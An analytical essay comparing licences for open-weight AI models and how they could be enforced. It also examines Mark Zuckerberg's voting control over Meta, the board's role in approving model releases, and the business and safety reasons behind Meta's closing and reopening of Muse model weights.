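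Other Chinese developers' licences vary widely. In *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, Old Zhang's AI Learning contrasts DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, released under MIT or Apache 2.0, with MiniMax M2.7, whose licence bans commercial use without written permission. Among American developers, Nvidia lets people distribute its models, changed or unchanged, if they include a notice and a copy of the licence.

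| Licence | Example | Who needs the maker's permission | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License | Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users in March 2025 | No rights for EU companies and residents to multimodal models; naming rules; acceptable use policy |
| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | Businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue that sell access to the model | Distillation allowed |
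| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Groups with over $20 million in yearly revenue that sell access to any language model | Very large products must display "Kimi K3" |
| MiniMax licence | MiniMax M2.7 | Anyone with a commercial use | Otherwise similar to MIT |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | Nvidia's models | Nobody | Distributors pass on the licence and a notice; Nvidia claims no ownership of outputs |
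| Apache 2.0 | Muse Glimmer, gpt-oss | Nobody | Distributors keep the notices and mark changed files |
| MIT | GLM-5.2 | Nobody | Distributors keep the copyright notice |

### A start-up, a hospital, a cloud host and a social network

Suppose a start-up with $3 million in yearly revenue sells a homework tutor to American schools and wants to build it on a fine-tuned model. It can use every model in the table without asking permission, except MiniMax M2.7. If it uses Llama 4, it must display "Built with Llama," and if it distributes the fine-tuned model, the model's name must begin with "Llama." If it uses Kimi K3, it can choose any name until the tutor becomes very popular. If the start-up later sells other companies access to its model and passes $20 million in revenue, it will need an agreement with Moonshot if it chose Kimi K3, or with Meta if it chose Muse Spark Open.

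A hospital in Munich with $600 million in yearly revenue wants a model to summarise patients' records for its doctors. The hospital can't use Llama 4 because it is based in the EU. It can use Muse Spark Open because it won't sell access to the model, and Kimi K3 because the use is internal.

The hospital's obligations under K3's licence are less clear if the model also drafts letters to patients. Moonshot's exemption covers only uses that keep the outputs from third parties, and a patient is presumably a third party. The hospital still needs no agreement, because it doesn't sell access to a model. But its services bring in $50 million a month, so Moonshot could argue that the hospital has to display "Kimi K3" prominently on the services' user interface. It is unclear whether a letter has a user interface, which is the kind of ambiguity Duan was worried about. The insurer from the earlier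 example has the same problem with its letters to customers, and a cautious lawyer would advise both to use GLM-5.2 instead.

Under Llama 4's licence, a cloud host with $50 million in revenue could start selling access to the model by the token today, provided it passed on the terms and notices. For Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3, it would have to negotiate with the maker first, and the maker could ask for money, impose conditions or refuse. It could sell access to a model released under MIT, Apache 2.0 or Nvidia's licence without anyone's consent.

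The last customer is a social network that competes with Meta, had 900 million monthly users in March 2025, and wants to put an assistant in its app. To use Llama 4, it would have to ask Meta for permission. Muse Spark Open looks easier because, according to Financial Express, the restriction covers selling access through an API or a similar service, which the network wouldn't be doing with an assistant in its own app. With Kimi K3, the network would only have to show the model's name, unless one of its affiliates sells access to language models. In that case, it would need Moonshot's agreement for the assistant too.

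### What can the maker enforce?

A company can enforce these terms only if it finds out that someone has broken them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 2,136,775 downloads by 16 August 2026, according to ChatSlide. Many were probably partial or automated requests, since that many complete copies would total about 3.3 million terabytes. Even so, Moonshot can't know who has the files or what they do with them. When Meta ends a Llama licence, it can order the user to delete the model, but it can't inspect the user's computers to check.

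The legal basis for these licences is also less certain than for ordinary software licences. Copyright protects source code that a programmer wrote, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers weights, which are numbers that an algorithm produced. ScanCode LicenseDB's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, a permissive licence written for models, deals with this doubt by granting rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law.

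If copyright doesn't apply, the maker may have to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. A gate on Hugging Face, like the one Meta uses for Muse Spark Open, makes it easier to show that a particular person accepted the terms. The gate is little help against someone who got the files from a colleague.

Even public breaches may have no visible consequence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it had made from Llama 3.3. Meta's licence required the model's name to begin with "Llama," but the model has stayed on Hugging Face under the name DeepSeek gave it.

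A company that uses a model through a hosting service might easily miss a condition in the licence file, because it doesn't have to download the model. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI. The licence, which Willison quotes, required large products to display the model's name. Yuskeselieva, in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, leaves open whether Cursor met that condition, and thinks the parties settled the matter between themselves.

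Acceptable use policies are probably the hardest terms to enforce. Fraud is already a crime, and the threat of losing a licence won't deter a fraudster who isn't afraid of prison. Meta also has little hope of enforcing a contract against a foreign army such as China's, which has allegedly used Llama. The policy does affect people who want to stay within the law. In November 2024 Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use. They would otherwise have had a reason to avoid Llama, so in practice Meta was choosing which armed forces could use it openly.

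The terms for cloud hosts are much easier to enforce. A host has to advertise the model to sell it, so Meta can find the host with a web search. The host also has revenue to lose, and its business customers will want to know that it has the right to offer the model.

### Do the clauses bind the likeliest competitors?

The 700-million clause did little to restrain the companies that could build a better model than Llama. It didn't apply to OpenAI, which had far fewer than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 and already had a stronger model. Microsoft was large enough, but the clause gave it a reason to make a deal, and it launched Llama 2 jointly with Meta and offered the model to its cloud customers from the first day. The clause was a more serious obstacle for a big social network without a good model of its own, which would have had to ask Meta, its competitor, for a licence.

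Muse Spark Open's licence gives Meta even less protection against rival developers, because a laboratory can distil the model and use what it learns in a competing one. Meta instead controls the sale of access, and a host needs its consent once sales pass $20 million. Suppose a host serves insurers with two thousand employees each, and each employee uses a million tokens of output a day, enough for ten complicated claims. At the $4.25 per million tokens that Meta charges for its closed Muse Spark, each insurer would pay about $2.1 million over 250 working days, and ten insurers would take the host past the threshold. Any host big enough to challenge Meta's own service would therefore need Meta's consent.

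The blog Interconnected calls the same $20 million threshold in Kimi K3's licence "comically low," because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Hosts have offered K3 despite the requirement. Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Nagle and Yue attributed the low prices of open models to competition among hosts, but there was almost none among K3's hosts. That may be only because the hosts had just started, or because K3 is expensive for everyone to run. Still, hosts that need the maker's agreement might well end up charging the maker's price.

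Requiring a contract also gives governments a way to block sales of a model. If the US government banned American companies from doing business with Moonshot, a large American host could no longer sign the agreement it needs to sell K3. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.2 requires no such agreement, so the government would have to ban the use of the model itself.

For customers who rent the model from a host, these clauses weaken the claim that anyone can leave. If an insurer rents Muse Spark Open and Meta refuses to renew the host's agreement, the insurer has to find another host that Meta accepts or that has less than $20 million in revenue, buy hardware to run the model itself, or change models.

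## Who controls the companies that make the argument?

Meta can refuse to let a cloud host sell Muse Spark Open, and it can keep its next model to itself. Mark Zuckerberg has the final say within Meta on both decisions. He is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. In August he told Axios that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss.

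### How 13 percent of the shares carry 61 percent of the votes

In most companies each share carries one vote, so only someone who owns more than half the shares can be sure of winning every vote. Meta has dual-class shares. Class A shares, which anyone can buy on the stock exchange, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten.

Suppose a company has 2.2 billion one-vote shares and 340 million ten-vote shares, and its founder owns all the ten-vote shares. He owns about 13 percent of the company's shares. His shares carry 3.4 billion votes and everyone else's carry 2.2 billion, so he has about 61 percent of the votes.

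Mark Zuckerberg controls 99.8 percent of Meta's Class B shares and 60.8 percent of the votes, according to the *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) that Meta sent to shareholders before their annual meeting. He holds about 13.5 percent of all shares, based on the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing. The investment company BlackRock has nearly half as many shares as he does, but only 2.8 percent of the votes.

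Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million shares, almost a third of what he has, and stay in control. Class B shares, which have ten votes each, generally become one-vote Class A shares when their owner sells them. If he owns a fraction *f* of all the shares as Class B and everyone else has one-vote shares, he keeps his majority as long as 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which means *f* must be greater than one eleventh.

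If he sold more than that, the other shareholders still couldn't replace the board quickly. Shareholders now elect all the directors every year, but if the Class B shares ever carry less than half the votes, Meta's rules divide the directors into three groups with three-year terms, and only one group is elected each year. Replacing most of the board would then take two annual elections.

### What the other shareholders want

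In May 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management asked Meta's shareholders to support giving every share one vote and phasing out the extra votes over about seven years. It argued that Zuckerberg's control had led to poor oversight. It cited a $190 million settlement of a lawsuit in which shareholders accused directors of failing to supervise him on privacy, and the $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025, when investors were worried about the company's spending on AI.

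The proposal received 1.313 billion votes in favor and 3.648 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It would have failed even if every other shareholder had supported it. It was only a request, so the board could have ignored it even if it had passed.

Meta doesn't publish separate results for each share class, but subtracting Zuckerberg's votes gives a good estimate of how other shareholders voted. He controls about 3,419 million votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, other shareholders cast 229 million against it, and 85 percent of their votes were in favour. The assumption is reasonable because only 1,758 million Class A shares were represented at the meeting, so most of Zuckerberg's votes must have been against. NorthStar put outside support for the same idea at 88 percent in 2025. Many shareholders don't vote, but the votes in favour still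 came to about 60 percent of all the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control.

The table applies the same subtraction to other items, assuming that Zuckerberg always voted as the board recommended. It leaves out abstentions.

| Item, May 2026 | In favour, all votes | In favour, without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Yearly vote on executives' pay | 27% | 87% |
| Results published by share class | 20% | 65% |
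| Report on Meta's use of data for AI | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Re-election of Zuckerberg as a director | 94% | 79% |
| Re-election of John Elkann as a director | 83% | 45% |

Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat on Meta's board although shareholders other than Zuckerberg withheld more than half their votes from him. Most of those shareholders supported Zuckerberg, which suggests that they want more influence over him but don't want him to leave.

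Outside shareholders were much less interested in overseeing AI. About two thirds of their votes went against the report on AI data, and even more went against the assessment of chatbots. If every share had one vote, shareholders could replace Zuckerberg more easily, but these votes give little reason to expect that they would make Meta more careful about releasing models, or that they would make it release more weights. Investors who worry about Meta's spending on AI might object to giving the models away.

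The Treasurer of Illinois led the request to publish voting results by share class. The change would leave everyone's voting rights as they are, according to the case for it published by the investor coalition ICCR (2026). Meta's board replied that shareholders can already interpret the results using the ownership figures it publishes, and that few other companies with several share classes provide such a breakdown. The first point is fair, since those figures make the estimates above possible, but Meta could remove the need for estimates by publishing the actual numbers.

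### Meta's defence of founder control

Meta says its share structure lets the board and managers focus on the long term. It also says studies have found that such structures do not hinder performance, though it doesn't name the studies in its reply to NorthStar.

After Meta's shares fell in October 2025, Zuckerberg could keep spending on AI without worrying that angry investors would vote him out, which gives this defence some support. The same protection could help a company that gives models away, because the costs come immediately and the benefits may take years to appear. But it also lets a founder stop releasing models even if investors object.

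Meta also points to its independent directors. Nasdaq, where Meta's shares trade, doesn't require a company controlled by one person to have a majority of independent directors, but 11 of Meta's 12 directors count as independent. They meet regularly without Zuckerberg, and their leader, the former diplomat Robert Kimmitt, can call special board meetings and add items to the agenda.

Several of these directors have business ties to Meta. Patrick Collison's Stripe and Andrew Houston's Dropbox sell it services, and in 2025 Meta bought an AI company partly owned by Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that recommends new directors, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation until 2019. The board reviewed the companies' dealings with Meta and concluded that they do not interfere with the directors' judgment. The board may be right,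 but Zuckerberg can still vote out a director who qualifies as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

### Can the directors stop a release?

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said that under a new system, Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

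This would give the directors some power, because they could refuse to approve weak criteria. But Meta's essay doesn't say that they can block a release that fails their review. It also doesn't say whether they would review a model before Meta publishes it. Reviewing an open-weight model after its release would be too late.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* already sets risk thresholds according to how much a model would help someone carry out certain catastrophic attacks. Meta says it will review the framework at least once a year. It is unclear whether the directors will approve these thresholds or new ones.

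The April proxy statement, written before the promise, lists the duties of the board's committees. One oversees compliance for Meta's products, including generative AI. Another, which the board created in June 2025, reviews strategy and technology and met twice that year. Neither was responsible for approving criteria for model releases. Zuckerberg's essay names no committee, charter or starting date. It is unclear whether Meta has since written the new role into a binding document or whether the directors have used it to block or change anything.

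In September, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Meta's Zuckerberg Favors Evaluators Over Slowdown Of AI Development* quotes him calling this part of "our day-to-day work," which doesn't sound like a board decision. The delay may also have come before the directors had their new role. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he said independent experts and critics were reviewing Meta's AI work. They may find problems the company missed, but reviewing its work doesn't by itself let them stop a release.

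The larger difficulty is that Zuckerberg can replace the directors. A committee of independent directors recommends candidates and must approve anyone the board nominates. But shareholders can nominate candidates too, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect his own. Meta is a Delaware company, and Delaware law generally lets whoever holds most of the votes remove directors from a board like Meta's without giving a reason.

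Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), the board appoints the chief executive and the chair, so the directors formally have the power to dismiss Zuckerberg from both jobs. He could then replace them with people who would reappoint him. The board can also change the guidelines at any time, so a later board could easily remove the new role if Meta establishes it only there.

Meta's oversight of privacy has a firmer basis. An order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sets independence requirements for the directors who oversee Meta's privacy programme. An outside assessor also reviews the programme every two years. Zuckerberg can't cancel these arrangements by changing the board, because the agency can take action against Meta if it breaks the order. He has not proposed anything similar for AI model releases.

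### How the promise compares with stronger oversight

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) list several things they think effective oversight of AI companies requires. Both serve on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its decisions about what people may post.

| What Yoshino and Lemos want | What Zuckerberg has promised |
|---|---|
| Decisions that bind the company | Directors approve the criteria; the essay doesn't mention a power to block releases |
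| Overseers who control their own membership | Directors recommend candidates, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| Standards that the company can't change for convenience | Directors must approve the criteria |
| Published decisions and reasons | Nothing in the essay |

The two writers recommend something like their own institution, whose record also shows the limits of that approach. According to NorthStar's proposal, the Oversight Board criticised Meta in April 2025 for changing important moderation policies "hastily," but Meta had already made the changes by then.

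Zuckerberg replies in the essay that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases, and he encourages the others to adopt similar arrangements. He is right that the problem isn't unique to Meta, but boards can dismiss most chief executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return, so the board's formal power was weaker than it seemed. Still, Altman needed other people's support to get his job back, while Zuckerberg would need only his own votes. At Anthropic, which Yoshino and Lemos also discuss, an independent trust appoints some of the directors.

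### Who controls the other companies

Jensen Huang has much less formal control over Nvidia than Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta. Nvidia has one class of voting shares, and Huang owns less than 4 percent of them, so the other shareholders could elect directors who would replace him. Elon Musk's position is closer to Zuckerberg's. He has held most of the votes at SpaceX for years while owning less than half of its shares, and SpaceX is now the parent of his AI company.

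ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025 with about 11 percent. That stake doesn't show how Mistral's founders and investors divide the votes. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned roughly 84 percent of his company in early 2025, so he controlled it without needing special voting shares.

Founder control doesn't seem to predict whether a company will publish weights, or on what terms. Liang's company has released models under the MIT licence, while Meta, also founder-controlled, put more conditions on Muse Spark Open. Nvidia publishes models under fairly generous terms, although Huang has only a small stake. These are only a few companies, but they suggest that what a company sells matters more than how it divides its votes.

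### Does Zuckerberg's control make him inconsistent?

Mike Masnick, who has long argued for a decentralised internet, makes the best-known version of this charge in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). He agrees with most of what Zuckerberg says about open models but calls him "the exact wrong messenger." He holds Zuckerberg more responsible than anyone else for turning an open web, where anyone could build, into a closed service.

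His example is a company that gave people another way to use their Facebook accounts. Facebook told it to stop and then sued. In 2016 an appeals court held that continuing after the warning broke a law against computer misuse. Facebook's actions are in tension with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation. Accessing a private service against its owner's wishes is different from training on a model's answers, but in both cases a company is trying to stop others from building on what its service shows them.

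Masnick also thinks Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power only when Meta was losing the AI race. The timing is suspicious, but Zuckerberg had been making much the same argument since 2024. Meta was behind OpenAI then too, so the earlier date is better evidence that he has held the view for some time than that his motives are unselfish. Masnick accepts that Meta has released useful open-source software, including PyTorch, but thinks it almost always does so to improve its market position.

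None of this affects whether the argument is sound. If many people with capable AI can check one another, they can do so even if the person making the argument controls 61 percent of a company's votes. Masnick's complaint is about whether people should trust Zuckerberg to deliver what he promises, and he doesn't claim that Zuckerberg's control makes the argument unsound.

The charge of inconsistency has a reasonable answer. Zuckerberg wants people and institutions to check one another, and they can do so even if each company has a single strong leader. A town with ten bakeries has competition even if each bakery has a different sole owner. On this view, it doesn't matter how Meta divides its votes as long as customers can go elsewhere.

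The answer works better for bakeries than for Meta, whose apps had an average of 3.58 billion daily users in December 2025. People can't easily leave a messaging service if all their friends use it. Zuckerberg also says in the essay that no one should be the sole decision-maker at a laboratory, so by his own standard, how Meta makes decisions matters as well as how many competitors it has. The directors' new role is his attempt to meet that standard, but it falls short as long as he can replace them.

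How much Zuckerberg's control matters to someone depends on what they need from Meta. An insurer that has already downloaded Muse Glimmer can keep using it whatever he decides, because the Apache 2.0 licence gives the insurer permanent rights as long as it follows the terms. Zuckerberg also has no say over models from Nvidia or DeepSeek.

An insurer waiting for Glimmer's successor is in a weaker position because Zuckerberg can decide whether, when and under what licence Meta releases it. Meta has already moved from open models to closed ones and partly back. The insurer can protect itself by testing another company's model now, so that it has an alternative to switch to.

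People who use Meta's free agent depend on Zuckerberg most. They have no weights to keep and must trust Meta to keep offering the free version and the private mode. If Zuckerberg decides to end either, the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

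## Why did Meta close its best models and later release some weights?

Zuckerberg has twice used his power over releases to change Meta's policy on publishing weights. From 2023 to 2025, Meta published the weights of its best language models. In April 2026, it kept its best model closed. Since August, it has published weights again, but never those of its best model at the time.

### The business reasons of 2024

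In his July 2024 letter on open source, Zuckerberg also explained what Meta would gain from giving Llama away. Shibu reports in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* that Zuckerberg complained about building Meta's services on Apple's products, saying Apple charged developers a fee, imposed "arbitrary rules" and blocked new features. He did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He hoped Llama would become the industry standard, which he thought would require Meta to keep it open "generation after generation."

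Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta did not sell access to models. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue."

Neither reason had to last, because a company with a strong model of its own doesn't depend on a rival's, whether or not it publishes the weights, and Meta could start selling access whenever it liked. Zuckerberg had also kept open the option of withholding models for safety reasons. According to Nolan, he said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to open a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

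### How Meta came to close Muse Spark

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to rank models, but a Meta executive denied this. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, according to *Life After Llama*.

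On 30 July, Zuckerberg announced a new aim in a short Meta letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have an AI that knows them deeply and helps them achieve their goals, often through glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with unnamed companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He said Meta had the infrastructure to build this technology and could deliver it to billions of people "across our products." He still wanted to share AI's benefits widely, but said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

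In December, Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg was moving Meta towards models that could make money, according to Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」 朱克伯格亲自指挥 训练工具包括通义千问* (2025). Bloomberg's sources said that Wang favoured closed models, and that managers had told some employees to stop talking publicly about open source while Meta reconsidered it. They also said Meta was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train its next model. All three have open weights, so if the report is right, Meta built its closed model with help from other companies' open-weight models.

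Meta launched that model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It scored 52 on an index that combines ten tests, while the better of the two Llama 4 models had scored 18, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Three models from other companies scored between 53 and 57. Zuckerberg promised that day to include new open-source models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

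In June, Wang gave a safety reason for the closure. Muse Spark had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026). Wang said Meta has many ways to reduce such risks in a product, but that doing so is "much harder" with an open model.

### The releases of 2026

| Date | Model | Weights | Compared with Meta's best at the time | Reason Meta gave |
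|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Withheld | It was the best | Risks are harder to reduce in an open model |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published | Much smaller; Meta distilled it from Muse Spark | The new laboratory was running, so open releases could resume |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Withheld | They were the best | Security and performance |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Published | Less capable than Muse Wonder | Everyone should have access to the best models |
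| 9 November | Muse Ember | Sold as a service | Meta's smallest model | Low cost for agents' repetitive work |

Muse Glimmer was good for its size but not exceptional. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* found that it beat Alibaba's similar Qwen3.6 on most of Meta's own tests but scored slightly lower on an independent index. In the essay published that day, Zuckerberg said Meta would release "some" open models "soon," and PPC Land noted that those two words committed him to little.

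Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder as a "much larger and more advanced class of models" than Muse Spark, according to Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). Meta says Muse Wonder beats the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*.

Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta said it did this because "we want everyone to have access to the best models." But TechCentral.ie, drawing on Bloomberg, reported Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Both statements can be true only if "access" includes paying Meta to use a model.

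Muse Ember followed in November. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Meta trained Ember with Muse Wonder Full and expects customers to use the two families together, with Wonder planning the work and Ember doing most of it.

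### Safety, revenue or competition?

If safety decided which weights Meta published, Meta would withhold the models that could do the most harm and publish the rest, regardless of how much it could charge for them. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Zuckerberg raised the possibility of closing models for safety in 2024, well before Meta had a model to sell. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. It kept the more capable Muse Wonder closed.

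But Muse Spark Open is a later version of the model that Meta had considered too risky to open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* calls even version 1.1 "a significant upgrade" on the original, and Meta published the weights of version 1.2. The extra training may have dealt with the risks Wang described, though people who have the weights can weaken its effects. Safety concerns also don't easily explain why Meta launched Muse Ember as a paid service, since Meta built it for routine work and it is presumably less dangerous than Muse Spark Open. Meta may still publish Ember's weights later.

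If Meta cared mainly about revenue, it would keep the models that customers pay most for and publish those it had already replaced. Its choice of models fits this well. Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. In September it launched Muse, a personal agent with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and access to Wonder Full costs up to $200. By the time Meta published Spark 1.2's weights, it was selling version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. So Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open releases don't hurt Meta's revenue no longer holds.

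Meta's capital spending is also much higher than in 2024. It reached $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier, and left Meta with only $784 million of free cash flow, according to PPC Land. Subscriptions alone would not cover that spending soon. At $20 a month, Meta would need 518 million subscribers to bring in that much each quarter, before paying to run their agents. Advertising, which earned $59.36 billion that quarter, still pays for most of what Meta does, and some of the new computers serve the advertising business. But investors want AI to earn money too, and Meta's shares rose about 4 percent on the day it launched Muse Wonder, as KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* reported.

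Revenue explains the events of April less well. Muse Spark was free to use, and only selected partners could get it through an API, so Meta closed the model three months before it had much to sell. That makes sense if Meta was preparing to charge for later versions, as Bloomberg's December report suggests. The release of a model as strong as Muse Spark Open is harder to explain by revenue alone, because it competes with Meta's own service. The licence reduces that competition by requiring larger hosts to reach an agreement with Meta.

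Competition may explain why Meta published Llama anyway. A company that is behind has few paying customers to lose and can win developers by giving its model away. Once it catches up, it has more to gain from charging. Meta published Llama when OpenAI was ahead, and closed Muse Spark when it had nearly caught up. The reception of Llama 4 doesn't fit this explanation well, since Meta fell further behind and then moved away from openness. Perhaps Llama 4 convinced Zuckerberg that openness wasn't winning enough developers to justify giving models away. That is plausible, but if falling behind can lead to either more openness or less, we can't use competition to predict much about what Meta will do next.

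Meta's return to open weights makes more sense because it now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for people who will pay for the best model, and with Chinese developers for people who want to download a model. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open matches the leading Chinese open models and sometimes beats them. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) thinks open releases could set Meta apart from its closed American rivals and help it ask for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* adds that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted more control over their models.

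Muse Glimmer came out 25 days after Moonshot's Kimi K3, but K3 can't have caused the whole policy change, because Zuckerberg had promised in April to release open models.

Revenue and competition together best explain which models Meta has published. Safety may explain some of the delay in releasing weights. Muse Spark 1.2 was on the market by 10 August, at least 66 days before its weights came out. Meta may have spent that time on safety training, but it also kept the two-month advantage that Zuckerberg calls "incredibly valuable."

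What Meta does with Muse Wonder will be better evidence. If Meta publishes the weights soon after a better model goes on sale, the commercial explanation will look stronger. If it still withholds them after Chinese developers have published equally capable models, safety will be a more convincing reason, because withholding them will protect little revenue.

### Holding a model and having access to it

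In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open source would spread power because people would have the model themselves. In the 2025 letter and the August essay, he still writes about putting power in people's hands, but he mainly means the power to tell an agent what to do.

Meta runs its Muse agent in its own cloud on a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The user can watch Muse browse the web and decide whether it may read or send email, but Meta chooses the model behind the agent and can replace that model.

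For most people, access to a model is more useful than its weights. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord can use a free app right away, whereas two Mac Studios that can run Muse Spark Open cost $44,598. A free AI agent for a billion people would probably do more to make access to legal help more equal than weights that few of them could run.

But if the landlord and the tenant both use Muse, they can check each other but not Meta. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls what Zuckerberg offers "a terminal to the king's computer." Suppose a journalist uses Muse to investigate how Meta treats its advertisers. Meta runs the computer that holds her notes, and could limit what Muse does for her or close her account. With an open model on her own machine, she would not have to trust Meta with the investigation.

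Zuckerberg could reply that the journalist can use a competitor's agent. That is a reasonable answer as long as the services are about equally good and switching is easy. But switching may get harder as an agent learns someone's habits and connects to their email, calendar and bank. The answer also relies on competition between a few large companies, a situation the 2024 letter treated as a problem that open source would solve.

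Daly also rejects the idea that the only options are for an elite to control superintelligence or for Meta to distribute it to everyone. He suggests measures such as independent audits, liability for harm and publicly funded research. These could limit a provider's power over its users without anyone publishing weights.

### The private mode, the free version and the auction

Zuckerberg promises three things that could make users less dependent on Meta. The most specific is a private mode that Meta can't see into. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised Muse Confidential VM for later in the year. Meta would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds.

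This would be a large change. According to Axios, Meta's policies in August let it train its AI on nearly everything people did with its older assistant, Meta AI, though it had recently added an incognito mode. Muse already lets people opt out of training, and Meta says it doesn't share their conversations with its advertising systems. But users have to trust Meta to follow these rules, whereas encryption would stop it from reading the data even if it changed them.

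The encryption is harder to provide for an agent than for WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp only has to carry an encrypted message from one phone to another, but an agent has to read an email to answer it, so the text must be decrypted in the data centre. Companies usually handle this with chips that hide a virtual machine's memory from whoever owns the computer. Users have to trust the chip and the software running in the virtual machine, unless independent experts can check both.

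A working private mode would also conflict with another of Zuckerberg's proposals. In the August essay on Meta's website, he says laboratories should help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. Meta could still notice unusual payments or very heavy use, but it couldn't read what users asked for in private mode.

The free version gives more people access but not control. Wang told Axios that most users should be able to do what they need with it, and that subscriptions help cover the cost of compute for heavy users. Meta said Muse Wonder would power the agent for subscribers first, so a paying landlord may already have a better model than a tenant on the free version.

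For people who want more compute, Zuckerberg proposes an auction that would give everyone the lowest possible price and use the capacity for whatever people "collectively find most valuable." PPC Land points out that he doesn't say how it would work. Suppose Meta auctions 1,000 hours of agent time and charges every winner the lowest winning bid. If law firms bid $5 an hour for 700 hours and tenants bid $1 an hour for 600, the firms get 700 hours, the tenants get the other 300, and everyone pays $1 an hour.

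If the firms want 1,100 hours instead, they buy all 1,000, the price rises to $5, and the tenants are left with the free version. The auction gives compute to the most valuable use only if value means willingness to pay, which depends partly on how much money people have. Meta would also influence the price by deciding how much compute to offer. If it offered only 650 hours in the first case, the firms would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise from $1 to $5.

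| Promise | Control that moves to users | What Meta keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Private mode | Some control over use, because Meta can't watch what people do | The power to close accounts, and the other four kinds of control |
| Free version | None, though more people get in | All five kinds |
| Compute auction | Some control over use, because bidders help to set the price | The rules, the amount of compute on offer, and the other four kinds |
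| Published weights, for comparison | Use within the licence, behaviour and the availability of existing copies | The next model and Meta's own channels |

If Meta trains agents to follow each person's goals, as Zuckerberg promises, users will also have more say over how their agents behave, but Meta will still do the training and set the safety limits.

### Does Meta keep Muse Wonder "for itself"?

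In August, Zuckerberg warned about laboratories that keep powerful models "for themselves." He wrote that the warning applies however much a laboratory "rationalizes this activity in terms of responsibility and safety." Two months later, Meta withheld the weights of its most powerful model, partly for safety reasons.

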